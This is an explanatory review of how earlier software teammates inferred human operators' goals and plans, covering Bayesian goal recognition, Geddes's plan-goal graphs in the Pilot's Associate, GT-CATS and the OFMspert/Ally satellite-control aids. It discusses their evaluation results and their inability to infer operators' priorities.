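# Recognising a human teammate's goals and plans: the earlier systems and their limits for priorities

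## What a machine teammate tries to infer: goals, plans and priorities

Goal recognition is the area of artificial intelligence that tries to infer a person's goal from their actions so far. Plan recognition also tries to infer the method they are using and, from that, their likely next steps. One of the older practical hopes for both is a machine teammate, software that watches a pilot, controller or astronaut at work and helps without waiting for instructions.

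A *goal* is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about. A *plan* is a set of steps, often only partly ordered, for reaching the goal. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013) illustrates both with an imaginary space station. An operator's goal is to get more electrical power. One plan is to open an access panel and then shut off two experiments, in either order. The *task* is the work the operator is doing now, which consists of the goal and the plan in use.

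*Priorities* are how much a person cares about competing qualities of the work, such as speed and safety. They can take the form of a ranking or numerical weights. An operator in a hurry might carry out the same shutdown faster than one worried about the experiments. *Intent* is the general word for what a person means to do. It covers goals, plans and priorities, so saying that a system "infers intent" doesn't make clear which of them it infers.

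A program that labels a stretch of sensor data "walking" is doing activity recognition, a related but simpler problem. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) distinguishes it from goal recognition because the label identifies a low-level activity but not the person's overall objective.

### Why inference saves instructions

*Using Plan Recognition in Human-Computer Collaboration* (Lesh, Rich and Sidner, 1998) starts with the example of two people locked out of their car. When one picks up a brick, the other understands why without being told. The paper then measures how much less a user has to explain to an email assistant that has plan recognition. Without it, the user had to announce each goal (reading a message, replying to it, filling in the reply) before clicking on anything, because the assistant had no other way to keep track. With it, the user could just click,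 and the assistant asked a question when the clicks fitted more than one purpose.

Over 100 randomised trials, simulated users had to state an average of 4.4 goals per plan when the assistant did not use plan recognition. With recognition, they volunteered none and answered 1.2 clarification questions. The number of questions depends on how long the assistant waits before asking. When it asked after a single unexplained action, it asked 2.6 questions per plan, and the user's purpose was never ambiguous for long enough to matter. When it waited for three such actions, it asked only 0.83, but the purpose stayed ambiguous for about two steps of each plan. The plans were randomly generated, and Lesh and colleagues warn that performance depends heavily on the domain and on how designers structure the library of methods. Real people who stray from their plans or change their minds would presumably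 have to answer more questions.

A machine that recognises its teammate's plan can reduce the work of controlling equipment as well as the need to talk. In *Plan Recognition for Space Telerobotics*, Goodman and Litman describe an astronaut operating a robot that has two arms and a camera on each hand. Controlling both arms at once is awkward. A system that recognised the current task and noticed that the second arm was idle could use that arm to film the first from the side, then return control as soon as the operator tried to move it.

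Schneider's (2020) dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, treats this as implicit coordination, in which team members fit their actions together without explicit messages. Explicit messages take more effort when one person has to brief several software agents. Schneider borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's definition of an intention as a fairly stable attitude that favours some course of action and influences the person's later reasoning. This stability makes intentions worth inferring, because recognising an intention would be of little use for prediction if intentions changed with every action.

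Schneider reports that Christopher Miller, who had worked on systems that infer intent automatically, thinks such inference invites misunderstanding and that people should instead call short, named "plays", as a sports team does. Schneider replies that a play called at a high level still leaves details open, and the agent needs some grasp of the situation and of the person's intent to fill them in.

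### Where the idea came from

Plan recognition grew out of attempts to make computers follow stories and conversations. In the 1970s Roger Schank and colleagues represented familiar situations, such as restaurant visits, as "scripts", which worked as long as nothing unusual happened. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, set out BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how people understand other people's actions. Its designers had interrupted descriptions of someone's behaviour to ask volunteers what the person was up to. The volunteers tended to settle on one hypothesis and revise it rather than keep several in mind. Other early programs advised users of an algebra package or interpreted requests in ordinary language. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, argued that a question-answering system should recognise the user's unstated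 plans to give a useful reply. Kautz (1987), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition*, offered what he presented as the first formal account of the process, independent of any one application.

### Candidates, observations and a score

Goal recognition works from observed actions to the goal behind them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an inverse problem because planning works from a goal to the actions that reach it. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) uses the usual formal statement of the problem, taken from 2009 work. It consists of a description of the starting situation and the available actions, a set of candidate goals, and a sequence of observations, which may be incomplete. A recognition system then needs a rule for scoring each candidate goal against the observations.

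One rule favours the goal with the most landmarks already completed, where landmarks are the actions that anyone pursuing that goal must take. Another, from *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991), prefers the explanation with the fewest separate plans. In Kautz's example, someone fetches a gun, which in a small library of plans is a step in either hunting or robbing a bank. The observer should conclude only that one of the two is under way. If the person then goes to a bank, the rule picks robbery, because that one plan explains both actions, while the innocent explanation needs two, a hunting trip and a cheque to cash.

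Most people would hesitate, because bank robbers are rare. Kautz acknowledges that a probabilistic method has a major advantage on this point: it can represent the fact that some plans are likelier than others before anyone has done anything. Bayes' rule does this in one line:

P(goal | observations) ∝ P(observations | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of the goal before the observations. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability of these observations if the person has that goal. The probability of each candidate goal given the observations is the product of its two terms divided by the sum of the products for all candidates.

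In the space station example, the operator might want more power or more oxygen, and can pursue either goal by producing more or using less. To produce more power, the operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B. To produce more oxygen, the operator takes the same two steps and then starts the oxygen generator. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the goals are equally likely beforehand and that operators pick each method half the time. The software then detects that panel 1 has been opened and generator B started. These observations have a likelihood of 0.5 under either goal. Multiplying by the prior probability gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for each, so each goal ends up with probability 0.5. The software can infer that the operator is trying to produce more, but not whether the goal is power or oxygen.

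Next the operator turns to something unrelated. An operator who wanted power has finished, so the likelihood of moving on is 1. An operator who wanted oxygen still has a step to take, and the likelihood of doing something else first is 0.25. The products are now 0.25 for power and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for oxygen, and the probability of the power goal rises to 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8. The evidence here is an action that has not happened, which earlier models could not use, according to Goldman and colleagues, because they did not treat recognition as something that unfolds over time.

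Context enters through the prior. If the oxygen level has just dropped, the operator probably wants oxygen, and a prior of 0.2 for power and 0.8 for oxygen might be reasonable. The same actions then lead to different conclusions:

| Observations so far | Probability of the power goal, no warning | Probability of the power goal, after an oxygen drop |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 open, generator B running | 0.50 | 0.20 |
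| One unrelated action follows | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A second unrelated action follows | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Finding the likelihoods is harder than doing the arithmetic. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) lists the two most common kinds of model used to estimate them. One is a library of known plans, such as the plan-goal graphs that Norman Geddes drew up for cockpits. The other is a description of the actions possible in a domain, from which planning software can compute how someone with a given goal would behave.

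The simple form of the calculation also assumes that the candidate goals are mutually exclusive and that one of them is correct. But the station operator may want power *and* oxygen, and starting generator B serves both, so Goldman and colleagues allow for a person pursuing several plans at once. Omitting the true goal from the list is a worse problem, because the probabilities still add up to 1, so the calculation can give a confident but wrong answer. Goodman and Litman thought that complete plan libraries did not suit space robots, since operators in unfamiliar conditions make up new plans as they go and also make mistakes.

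### Whether the person wants to be understood

The likelihood also depends on the person's attitude to the observer. Kautz credits Cohen and colleagues with the two standard terms. In *keyhole recognition*, the person is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it, such as a pilot who knows the software is running but is too busy to care. In *intended recognition*, the person acts in order to be understood, like a surgeon who holds out a hand for an instrument. A cooperative person will avoid an ambiguous action when a clearer one is available, so the observer should learn more from each observation.

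Someone may also hide their goal, a case that *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* calls obstructed recognition. Schneider separates systems that assume honest behaviour from those that allow for deception, such as software that looks for network intruders who take extra steps to disguise an attack. When deception is possible, actions that fit a goal well may be meant to mislead, so the observer has to consider how likely those actions would be from someone trying to create that impression.

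The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that most methods assume the keyhole case, in which the person being observed does nothing to help or hinder the observer. This assumption fits a teammate poorly, because a teammate is on the same side and can be asked questions. Lesh and colleagues emphasise this point. Their email assistant narrows the search by starting from a partly agreed plan and the current focus of attention, and it asks the user when those are not enough.

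### Why, what and how

A machine that has correctly inferred the goal and the plan may still help in a way the person dislikes. To describe what is missing, Schneider adapts a 1992 scheme by William Rouse and colleagues that sorts the knowledge a team needs into "what", "how" and "why". In Schneider's version, *why* is the top-level goal, or mission, which is fairly stable and usually changes only when someone outside the team, such as a commander, changes it. *What* is the sequence of smaller goals that make up the mission, and it changes quickly as the team finishes one goal and starts the next. *How* is the manner in which the team should pursue those goals, and it changes with the situation.

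In many accounts of human work, "how" just means the next level down. For example, one surveys an area by flying a pattern, and flies the pattern by setting a course. Schneider points out that going down a level yields more goals to achieve and does not necessarily settle the manner of achieving them. He describes that manner using *quality goals*, a term from Sterling and Taveter's work on modelling software agents. These are criteria, such as safety or performance, that a person can rank and trade against one another. He proposes that the machine estimate the ranking. In the terms used here, "why" and "what" concern goals and plans, while "how" chiefly concerns priorities.

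His example is an aircraft sent to watch a target. The crew can list their tasks: find the target, confirm its identity, set up a surveillance pattern, keep the target in view and report. How they carry out those tasks depends on the circumstances. If the adversary can detect the aircraft, they might fly fast, to manoeuvre better and improve their chance of survival, and choose an altitude and distance from which one pass gives enough detail. If the adversary is less capable, they might fly slowly, to save fuel and watch for longer, and stay just far enough away that people on the ground are unlikely to see or hear them.

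The tasks are the same on both flights, so a system that reported "surveillance of the target" would be right both times. But if it slowed the aircraft down to save fuel on the first flight, it could get the crew killed. Earlier research had paid much less attention to how a person wants a task done than to what the task is. Of the 21 entries in Schneider's review of intent-estimation systems, 19 estimate what the person is doing or is about to do. He marks seven as dealing with how, but in his reading even those mostly handle it through the actions the software then chooses, without explicitly estimating what the person would prefer.

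## Geddes's plan-goal graphs and the Pilot's Associate

Fighter cockpits were among the first places where engineers tried to recognise the goals and plans of a person at work. Until then, the aircraft had just responded to the switches and control stick, and occasionally given an alert or a cue for landing or aiming. In *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, McCoy and Boys argued in the late 1980s that fighters planned for after 1995 would need something better, because their pilots would have more information to absorb, more to do and less time to do it.

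As a remedy, McCoy and Boys discuss an "electronic crewmember", software that takes over some of the pilot's work. A pilot in combat has no time to train or brief it. They list three ways it could learn what the pilot wants: from simple commands, from complex commands that it must break down into steps, and by inference from what the pilot does in the circumstances. The pilot could then manage the aircraft's systems rather than operate them, and could order something done without spelling out how.

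In their example, a pilot opens the "Systems" menu on a display. If the software has only a model of which commands can follow which others, it can infer that the pilot wants a function from that menu. If it also has a record of recent engine trouble, which the pilot must have noticed, it can infer that the pilot wants the detailed engine page.

The Pilot's Associate was probably the largest attempt to build such a crew member. The paper *The Pilot's Associate* describes it as a network of cooperating expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work and managed it jointly with the Air Force Wright Aeronautical Laboratories. One aim was to apply the agency's research on speech processing and knowledge-based software to a practical problem.

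### Scripts, plans and goals in one network

Norman Geddes devised the method the Pilot's Associate used to infer intent. His 1989 doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech, *Understanding Human Operators' Intentions in Complex Systems*, concerned operators in general, not only pilots. A program called OPAL (Operator Plan Analysis Logic) implemented the method. In *GT-CATS*, Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999) describe how OPAL works as part of a review of such programs, before presenting their own software for following airline pilots.

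According to that review, Hammer, Rouse and Rouse had earlier built a cockpit aid that used scripts like Schank's to represent flight procedures. It compared the crew's actions with a hierarchy of these procedures, classified them as correct, omitted or inexplicable, and dimmed each step on a display once the crew had performed it. In the experiment, four two-person crews flew three simulated flights, two of them with emergencies. Compared with paper checklists, the aid virtually eliminated procedural errors. But it could not help with actions outside its scripts, and much flying, especially in combat, follows no checklist.

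OPAL uses scripts too, and adds a plan-goal graph, a network that links goals to the plans that can achieve them. Each high-level goal branches into alternative plans, each plan into subgoals, and each subgoal into smaller plans, down to individual actions such as pressing a switch. A plan may also have a script for the parts that operators carry out in a roughly fixed order.

The links between plans and goals carry two kinds of constraint. *Feasibility constraints* specify the ranges of machine readings within which a plan can achieve a goal. When a plan could serve several goals, *ambiguity constraints* record which one it normally serves in the present conditions. Every plan and goal also has a list of others that an operator cannot pursue at the same time, though an exclusion may apply only in certain conditions.

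Before the operator does anything, OPAL marks some goals and plans as active because they come with the mission. It then takes each action through the same sequence:

1. It looks for the action in the active scripts. If it finds a match, it explains the action as a step in that procedure.
2. If no script matches, it uses the graph to check whether the action supports a plan that is already active.
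3. If that fails too, it searches the graph for other plans and goals that the action could support, subject to the constraints.
4. If it still finds nothing, it labels the action a possible error.

Because of this order, when an action fits both the current plan and a new one, OPAL attributes it to the current plan. This is usually sensible, and it resembles Kautz's preference for explanations with few separate plans. However, OPAL will be slow to detect a change of mind if the old and new plans begin with the same steps.

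### From a switch to a goal

Suppose a fighter is on its way to bomb a target. (Apart from the engine page, the details are imaginary.) The active goal is to reach the target, the active plan is to fly the planned route, and the pilot is partway through a script for checking a waypoint. Oil pressure in the left engine has just dropped. The pilot then takes five actions:

| Pilot's action | Where OPAL finds an explanation | What it concludes |
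|---|---|---|
| Selects the next waypoint | Active script | The waypoint check is continuing |
| Speeds up slightly | Active plan | The pilot is keeping to the route's timetable |
| Opens the engine page | Elsewhere in the graph | The pilot is dealing with an engine fault, to keep the aircraft flyable |
| Pulls back the left throttle | Elsewhere in the graph | The pilot is reducing thrust to protect the engine |
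| Lowers the landing gear at high speed | Nowhere | Possible error |

Neither the script nor the route plan includes calling up the engine page, so OPAL has to search. In this graph, the action belongs to two plans, a routine systems check and the handling of an engine fault. The routine check is feasible only when no enemy is near, but an enemy radar is tracking the aircraft. The fault plan is feasible only when an engine reading is outside its limits, as the oil pressure now is. The goal one link above that plan is to keep the aircraft flyable. The exclusion lists allow the pilot to pursue this goal while flying the route, so OPAL adds the new plan and goal to the active set and keeps the old ones.

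With the throttle, the ambiguity is one link higher in the graph, because reducing thrust is a plan that can serve two goals, protecting an engine and saving fuel. The graph's builders resolved this with an ambiguity constraint, which records that pilots normally reduce thrust to protect the engine when oil pressure is low. OPAL is therefore applying a rule about what a well-trained pilot would be doing, and has not established that this pilot is thinking about the engine.

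Calling the last action a "possible" error is prudent. McCoy and Boys, who also propose comparing expected actions with actual ones, list three things a mismatch may indicate: the software may be wrong about the pilot's activities and goals, the pilot may have left out a step, or the cockpit may have failed to show the pilot something critical. In the third case, the pilot needs information, and an error message would help little. An unexpected action that conflicts with nothing may also be a one-off, or the start of a second procedure alongside the first.

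### What the Pilot's Associate did with the inference

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a set of cooperating subsystems. One assessed the tactical situation and another assessed the aircraft's own systems. Two more made plans, and a fifth was the interface with the pilot. According to Callantine and colleagues, OPAL supplied its inferences to this interface and to the tactical planner.

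The interface used the inferred goals and plans to predict how the pilot would perform and which resources, such as information or weapons, the pilot would need. It also used them to classify the pilot's errors and predict their consequences. Classifying errors required knowing the pilot's goals as well as having a log of switch presses, because throttling back one engine is a mistake during a full-power escape but good practice after a loss of oil pressure.

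The inference also determined what appeared on the screens. Each plan had a list of the information it required. An algorithm chose displays one after another until it had covered the requirements of all the active plans or had run out of space. In the example, once OPAL had added the engine fault to the active set, the algorithm might bring up the engine readings and the distance to the nearest airfield.

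The pilot did not have to ask for any of this. But cockpit screens are small, so if OPAL had wrongly inferred an engine fault, the airfield display could have taken the space the pilot needed for the radar. A wrong inference in this design could therefore do more harm than no inference. The later Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate addressed this problem by showing the crew what it had inferred.

### How well it worked

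The first test of OPAL used a small simulated process rather than a cockpit. Callantine and colleagues report that participants controlled the process while messages appeared on their screens. Each message described a plan or goal, and the participant answered yes or no. Some messages came from the set OPAL had just inferred, and others were random. As hypothesised, participants said yes reliably more often to OPAL's messages. Further analyses looked for differences between participants, for effects of the test set-up and, because the messages were unfamiliar, for learning effects.

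Callantine and colleagues report the direction of this result but not its size. If participants had accepted 60% of OPAL's messages and 30% of the random ones, the hypothesis would have held, but OPAL would still have been wrong two times in five. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, since many of the random messages would have described plans that made no sense at that moment. And because participants could only accept or reject plans already in the graph, the test could not reveal goals that the graph left out.

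Other researchers judged their work indirectly, by whether the programs helped pilots perform better. Funk and Lind, for instance, considered their agent-based cockpit interface effective because pilots performed better with it than with a conventional one. Such results matter more to an air force than answers to yes-or-no questions. But they don't show how accurately the software inferred the pilot's intentions, since a better screen layout could improve performance even if those inferences were often wrong.

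Schneider notes that researchers have demonstrated associate systems in aircraft, helicopters, command and control, and cyber defence, all in research settings. In 1999, eight years after Banks and Lizza's paper, Callantine and colleagues wrote that the existing data on how often such software inferred the right goal were classified, proprietary or drawn from tasks simpler than managing a flight deck. They set out to produce public data with their own program, GT-CATS. It uses a different kind of operator model, but it also predicts a pilot's next actions and then tries to explain the actions the pilot takes.

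Ten airline pilots each flew five short flights in a partial simulator of the Boeing 757/767. The autopilot mode each pilot engaged showed which method the pilot was using, so the experimenters could score most explanations without relying on the pilot's word or an expert's opinion. GT-CATS registered 2,089 actions and explained 1,664 of them (80%) correctly. It had correctly predicted 1,069 of these and explained the other 595 only after revising its expectations. Of the 425 actions it did not explain correctly, 329 had no explanation.

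Those 329 actions come to six or seven per flight. Some may have been slips, but a program that raised an alarm over each one would soon annoy a crew. The crews were airline pilots following instructions from air traffic control, a setting that Callantine and colleagues describe as much more benign than air combat. The 80% is not an estimate of OPAL's accuracy, though it would be surprising if inference in a dogfight were easier.

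### Probabilities for competing goals

While Geddes was working on his thesis, Cooper, Horvitz and Curry took a different approach in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), written for NASA's Ames Research Center. They also wanted to infer a pilot's leading goal so that the cockpit could choose suitable displays. They compared logical and probabilistic methods and built a probabilistic prototype. It calculated the probabilities of three competing goals over time, starting from prior probabilities and the phase of flight, then updating them with evidence about the pilot's actions, conversations with air traffic control and radar findings.

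The difference shows up if the same fighter has no working oil-pressure sensor. Suppose the pilot has one of three goals: following the route, handling an engine fault or preparing the attack. Suppose also that the probability of opening the engine page is 0.05, 0.8 and 0.02 under these goals respectively, and that the probability of pulling back the left throttle is 0.05, 0.6 and 0.05. Applying Bayes' rule after each action, with these invented numbers, gives:

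| Evidence so far | Following the route | Handling an engine fault | Preparing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight only | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Pilot opens the engine page | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Pilot then pulls back the left throttle | 0.08 | 0.92 | Under 0.01 |

After the first action, the two leading goals are nearly tied, so the interface should wait. After the second, it has good reason to rearrange the displays. OPAL's sequence of checks allows no such intermediate result, because a constraint either holds or does not. Without the oil reading, the fault plan would have failed its feasibility check, and OPAL might have labelled two competent actions as possible errors.

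The table treats the pilot's goal as fixed, but a pilot's goals change during a flight and old evidence loses its value. Much of the work by Cooper and colleagues concerns reasoning over time. Horvitz has published snapshots of two runs of the prototype that differ only in two extra observations in neighbouring time periods, which shift the probabilities of the goals. The snapshots show that the method responds to evidence as intended, but trials with pilots are needed to measure how often the goal it rates most probable is the pilot's actual goal.

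Schneider writes that associate systems use "Bayesian graph structures" to reason about goals and the methods of achieving them. That fits the NASA prototype but not OPAL as Callantine and colleagues describe it. OPAL's graph contains conditions and exclusions, and none of its four steps calculates a probability. Later associates may have added probabilities, but OPAL, which was at the centre of the Pilot's Associate, seems to have worked by rules.

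### Building the graph and keeping it current

For each plan, an expert has to specify what it achieves, which actions it involves, when it is feasible and which other plans it rules out. The exclusion lists take a lot of checking, because any two plans might conflict. A graph with 100 plans has 4,950 pairs, and adding one more plan creates another 100. An expert can dismiss most pairs at a glance but would miss the interesting conflicts that way.

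The GT-CATS model covers only how pilots use the autopilot to navigate one family of airliners, yet its diagrams and conditions fill at least 20 pages of an appendix to the report. Airline captains helped to write the model, but the trials still led to changes so that it could explain certain heading adjustments and altitude settings. Callantine and colleagues say that the success of such work depends largely on the quality of the model.

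Schneider points out that associate systems are purpose-built, so later changes to the aircraft or to how crews operate it can mean further testing and upkeep. A new missile, for example, adds new plans and may change the range at which existing plans are feasible. Installing the software can also be expensive. The Cockpit Assistant System, a German associate for airline pilots, reportedly passed feasibility tests in flight, but the cost estimates for certifying it included a complete redesign of the cockpit automation.

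McCoy and Boys proposed inferring a pilot's intent by reversing the models of human performance that designers of new aircraft already built. These models start from a situation, work out the demands on the pilot, and predict a plan and then an action. Intent inference could start from the action and work back to the plan, the demands and the situation. A single analysis of the pilot's job would then serve both aircraft design and intent inference. The idea had not been tested as a system, and reversing the model is harder than running it forwards because one action can serve several purposes.

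Schneider observes that associate systems also assume that operators want to achieve their goals by the methods in the graph, a limit that more money would not remove. A pilot who finds a new way to escape a missile has an obvious goal, but the method is not in the graph. OPAL can recognise the goal only if at least one of the pilot's actions also belongs to a plan in the graph. Otherwise it treats the actions as a series of possible errors, at a time when the pilot has little patience for warnings.

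An episode from the GT-CATS trials shows a mild form of this. Air traffic control asked for a new heading, altitude and speed. GT-CATS predicted that the pilot would stay in one descent mode and press a switch to adjust the speed there. The pilot instead changed to a different mode and set the speed in that one. GT-CATS marked the speed change as unexpected and reported that the switch press was late, although the pilot no longer needed to press it. The program then found the right explanation, but only because its model included the second mode as an alternative.

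Correcting a mistaken associate is also difficult. Its representation of the operator's intent is embedded in the graph, and Schneider notes that neither the user nor other software agents can readily inspect it. An associate may recommend actions without giving the reasoning behind them. A pilot who disagrees can see that the displays are wrong but not which link in the graph caused the error.

### Where preferences between plans sit

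The constraints in a plan-goal graph could record a preference. A feasibility constraint can exclude a plan that experts consider too dangerous in certain conditions. Ambiguity constraints go further because, according to Callantine and colleagues, they represent the normative approach to a goal given the current readings. Such rules can reflect a judgement about safety or fuel, but that judgement comes from the people who built the graph and varies only with the state of the aircraft, regardless of who is flying.

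Suppose two pilots lose oil pressure on the way to the target, and one throttles back and carries on while the other turns for home. If the graph contains both plans, OPAL can tell them apart as soon as the pilots' actions differ. Each pilot's choice is also evidence of how they weigh completing the mission against protecting the aircraft, and a human wingman would probably remember it the next time something went wrong. OPAL's procedure has no step for inferring these priorities and no quantity representing them that it could update.

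McCoy and Boys come closer to providing one. In their forward model, the pilot ranks the available tasks by the number of demands each would meet, the time and resources needed, and other measures of desirability. The model might combine these into an expected net gain. The weights in such a formula would be priorities in the full sense, because they would determine how much extra time a pilot would accept to save fuel. But the modeller chooses the formula. When the model runs in reverse, it recovers the pilot's purpose and the demands behind it, but McCoy and Boys do not propose to recover the weights. They do want the software to identify the "relative priorities" of the pilot's activities, by which they mean the order in which the activities need attention.

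The probabilities of Cooper and colleagues don't show the pilot's priorities either. A probability of 0.92 that the pilot is handling an engine fault measures how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion that the pilot has that goal. It could be the same whether the pilot is willing to abandon the mission to save the engine or only wants to keep it running until the bombs are dropped.

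## OFMspert: inferring what a satellite controller is doing

While the Pilot's Associate was under development, Christine Mitchell's group at Georgia Tech built a similar aid for people who run satellite ground equipment. Callantine and colleagues point out that this calmer setting let the group design and test its ideas in stages. The group could also publish how often the software was right.

The setting was NASA's Multisatellite Operations Control Center in Greenbelt, Maryland. A satellite is in contact for only about ten minutes at a time, while its data pass through a chain of communication lines, recorders and computers to its mission's control room. A scheduling program sets up most of these chains, but its schedule can be twelve hours old, so it sometimes assigns equipment that has since failed or is busy with another satellite. The operator fixes such conflicts, watches for failures,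 answers requests for unscheduled contacts and takes down any chain set up by hand. Mitchell's group worked with a real-time simulation of the centre that covered 17 spacecraft, up to five of them at once.

### The operator function model

The group's description of this work is the operator function model. Mitchell (1990), in *Operator Function Modeling*, presents it as a network of activities on four levels. During inference, the upper levels serve as the operator's likely goals and plans:

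| Level in the model | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A goal | Control a current mission |
| Subfunction | A plan | Replace a failed component |
| Task | A small job within the plan | Find a replacement that nobody has booked |
| Action | A command or a request for a display page | Open a recorder's schedule |

In the operator function model, each arc between activities represents an event that starts or ends one of them. For instance, a recorder failure starts the replacement plan, and a successful replacement ends it. Several activities can be under way at once, and after an event the model gives a set of plausible activities rather than a single next step. Like a plan-goal graph, the model connects goals to actions, but it is built around the events that make each activity necessary.

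Mitchell calls the model prescriptive because it specifies what an operator should attend to in a given situation. The group first used it to design screens. In an experiment reported in *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks* (Mitchell, 1989), ten people used a display whose contents and layout followed the model, and ten others used an ordinary keyboard interface. People using the model-based display took an average of 57 seconds to notice that a satellite's data had stopped flowing, compared with 312 seconds for those using the keyboard interface. Neither interface inferred anything about its user, so the improvement did not depend on inference.

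### Posting expectations on a blackboard

OFMspert, short for "operator function model expert system", uses the same model to interpret the operator's actions. Its inference component, ACTIN (the Actions Interpreter), keeps its hypotheses on a blackboard, a workspace where separate pieces of software post and revise information. When an event occurs, one piece posts the goals, plans and jobs that the model predicts. When the operator acts, another posts the action, looks up which kinds of job it can serve and links it to every matching job on the blackboard.

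A 1988 paper by Patricia Jones, Mitchell and Kenneth Rubin, which Mitchell's 1989 report reprints, follows this process through an example with two satellites, PM and GEO:

| Event or action | What ACTIN does |
|---|---|
| Contact with PM and then GEO begins | Posts a goal of controlling each mission, with three jobs: check the data reaching the control room, check the data at the end of the equipment chain, check the hardware |
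| Operator opens the main telemetry page | Links the request to the control-room check for both satellites |
| A recorder in PM's chain fails | Posts a plan to replace it, with four jobs: find a recorder that is free now, find one that is not booked, find out how long the mission has left, give the replace command |
| Operator opens the main telemetry page again | Links the request to both control-room checks and to finding out how long the mission has left |
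| Operator opens another recorder's schedule | Links the request to finding a recorder that is not booked |
| Operator opens the schedule of a communication line | Finds no link |

The operator opens the telemetry page, a recorder fails, and the operator opens the page again. The second request might serve the old goal of monitoring the data, the new plan of replacing the recorder, or both. ACTIN links it to both, on the assumption that the operator takes as much information from each page as possible, a rule the paper calls "maximal connectivity". OPAL, by contrast, favours the plan already under way.

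The rule interprets actions in the operator's favour, so it can credit the operator with checks they did not make. Someone who opened the page only to see how long PM had left would also appear to have checked the data from both satellites, and a neglected check could go unnoticed. Mitchell accepts that the assumption "may or may not be true" in a given case. She writes in her 1990 report that the software can resolve the ambiguity later, but the example contains no such step. ACTIN also does not attach a probability to any of the links.

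The last action, a request for the schedule of a communication line, fails for a different reason. The schedule would help to replace a communication line, but the broken component is a recorder. In the 1988 paper, ACTIN could link an action only when it arrived, so this one would have stayed unexplained. Mitchell's 1990 report describes a list of unexplained actions that ACTIN re-examines as new events and actions come in. If a communication line failed a minute later, ACTIN might then be able to explain the earlier request.

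Events also trigger the removal of information from the blackboard. Once the operator has replaced the recorder, ACTIN assesses how well the operator's actions supported the plan, then removes the plan and its jobs. The action that opened the telemetry page stays while it still supports one of the control-room checks. The designers preferred to remove information late, because deleting a record too early could make a competent operator seem to have skipped a step.

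### Agreement with an expert and with operators

In her 1988 master's thesis, Jones tested these interpretations in two experiments, which Mitchell's reports summarise. One used the actions of ten operators, recorded in their last three sessions of an earlier study. An expert on the control centre read the logs, which also included every failure and every mission in progress, and judged the purpose of each action. Jones then compared these judgements with ACTIN's interpretations.

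In the other experiment, two operators each ran the simulated centre for seven sessions while explaining aloud why they took each action. When they forgot to explain, the experimenter sometimes asked "Why?" In some cases the operator gave a direct reason. In others the experimenter worked out the purpose from the information the operator went on to use.

| Type of action | Agreement with the expert (ten operators) | Agreement with spoken reasons (two operators) |
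|---|---|---|
| Set up a chain of equipment | 100% | 100% |
| Take down a chain | 97.1% | 100% |
| Answer a request for a contact | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Repair a scheduled chain | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Replace a component | 75.3% | 94.8% |
| Open the main telemetry page | 96.3% | 70.2% |
| Open a telemetry page for the end of a chain | 100% | 76.5% |
| Open a telemetry page for the middle of a chain | 87.1% | 84.3% |
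| Open a mission's schedule | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Open the centre's overall schedule | 50.3% | 75.5% |
| Open an equipment schedule | 21.8% | 90.3% |
| Open the events page | 17.7% | 53.9% |
| Open the page of pending missions | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Mitchell's 1990 report prints the two sets of figures the other way round. The 1989 labels must be right, because the separate counts for the two talking operators average to the figures in the last column.

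ACTIN did best on commands that change the equipment. These are easier to interpret, since an operator who orders the system to take down a chain almost certainly wants to do that. Requests for information are harder because one page can serve several purposes, and agreement on them ranged from 100% to below 20%.

Mitchell traces many of the mismatches to planning and browsing. Operators often looked up information for something that had not happened yet, and the working version of OFMspert had no planning or browsing activity to link these requests to. This could explain the 21.8% for equipment schedules. An operator may have a sensible reason to check which recorders will be free in ten minutes, but no event has yet triggered a matching activity in ACTIN. The two operators in the other experiment may have opened these schedules mostly after a failure, when ACTIN had a matching activity.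 The two columns differ in both the operators and the standard of comparison, so the gap between 21.8% and 90.3% does not show that experts are harder to agree with.

Some of the percentages are based on very few actions. The 33.3% for pending missions is the average of two operators' rates, four matches in six requests for one and none in three for the other. The experimenter also had to interpret what the operators said, and Jones had helped to build the program under test. Even so, this is better evidence than OPAL's yes-or-no test, because the operators gave their own reasons and could name a purpose that the model lacked.

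### Ally against a human assistant

For his doctoral research, James Bushman, an Air Force major, then enabled OFMspert to operate the equipment. The group called the result Ally and modelled its behaviour on a case study of two experienced people running the simulated centre together. In that study, the second person took on work when asked, but also watched for failures, issued reminders and offered to finish jobs the first had left unfinished.

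Ally's operator clicks buttons to choose how much of a task to delegate. When a component fails, for example, the operator can ask Ally just to find a replacement or to find one and install it. If Ally has found a replacement but not installed it, it offers to do so. It also monitors the data from every satellite without being asked, traces suspected faults and reminds the operator when they seem to have missed a request from the system. It gives no further reminder once the operator has declined its help, because the designers didn't want it to nag.

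*ALLY* (Bushman, Mitchell and colleagues, 1993) compared a person working with this software against a team of two people. Mitchell's 1990 report gives the details. Ten undergraduate Air Force cadets each worked in both arrangements. They had eight sessions of basic training, then three practice and four test sessions with a human assistant, and five practice and four test sessions with Ally. Each session lasted about 45 minutes. The experimenters measured performance in 16 ways, including the time taken to deal with hardware failures, software failures and schedule conflicts, and the number of correct answers to requests for unscheduled contacts.

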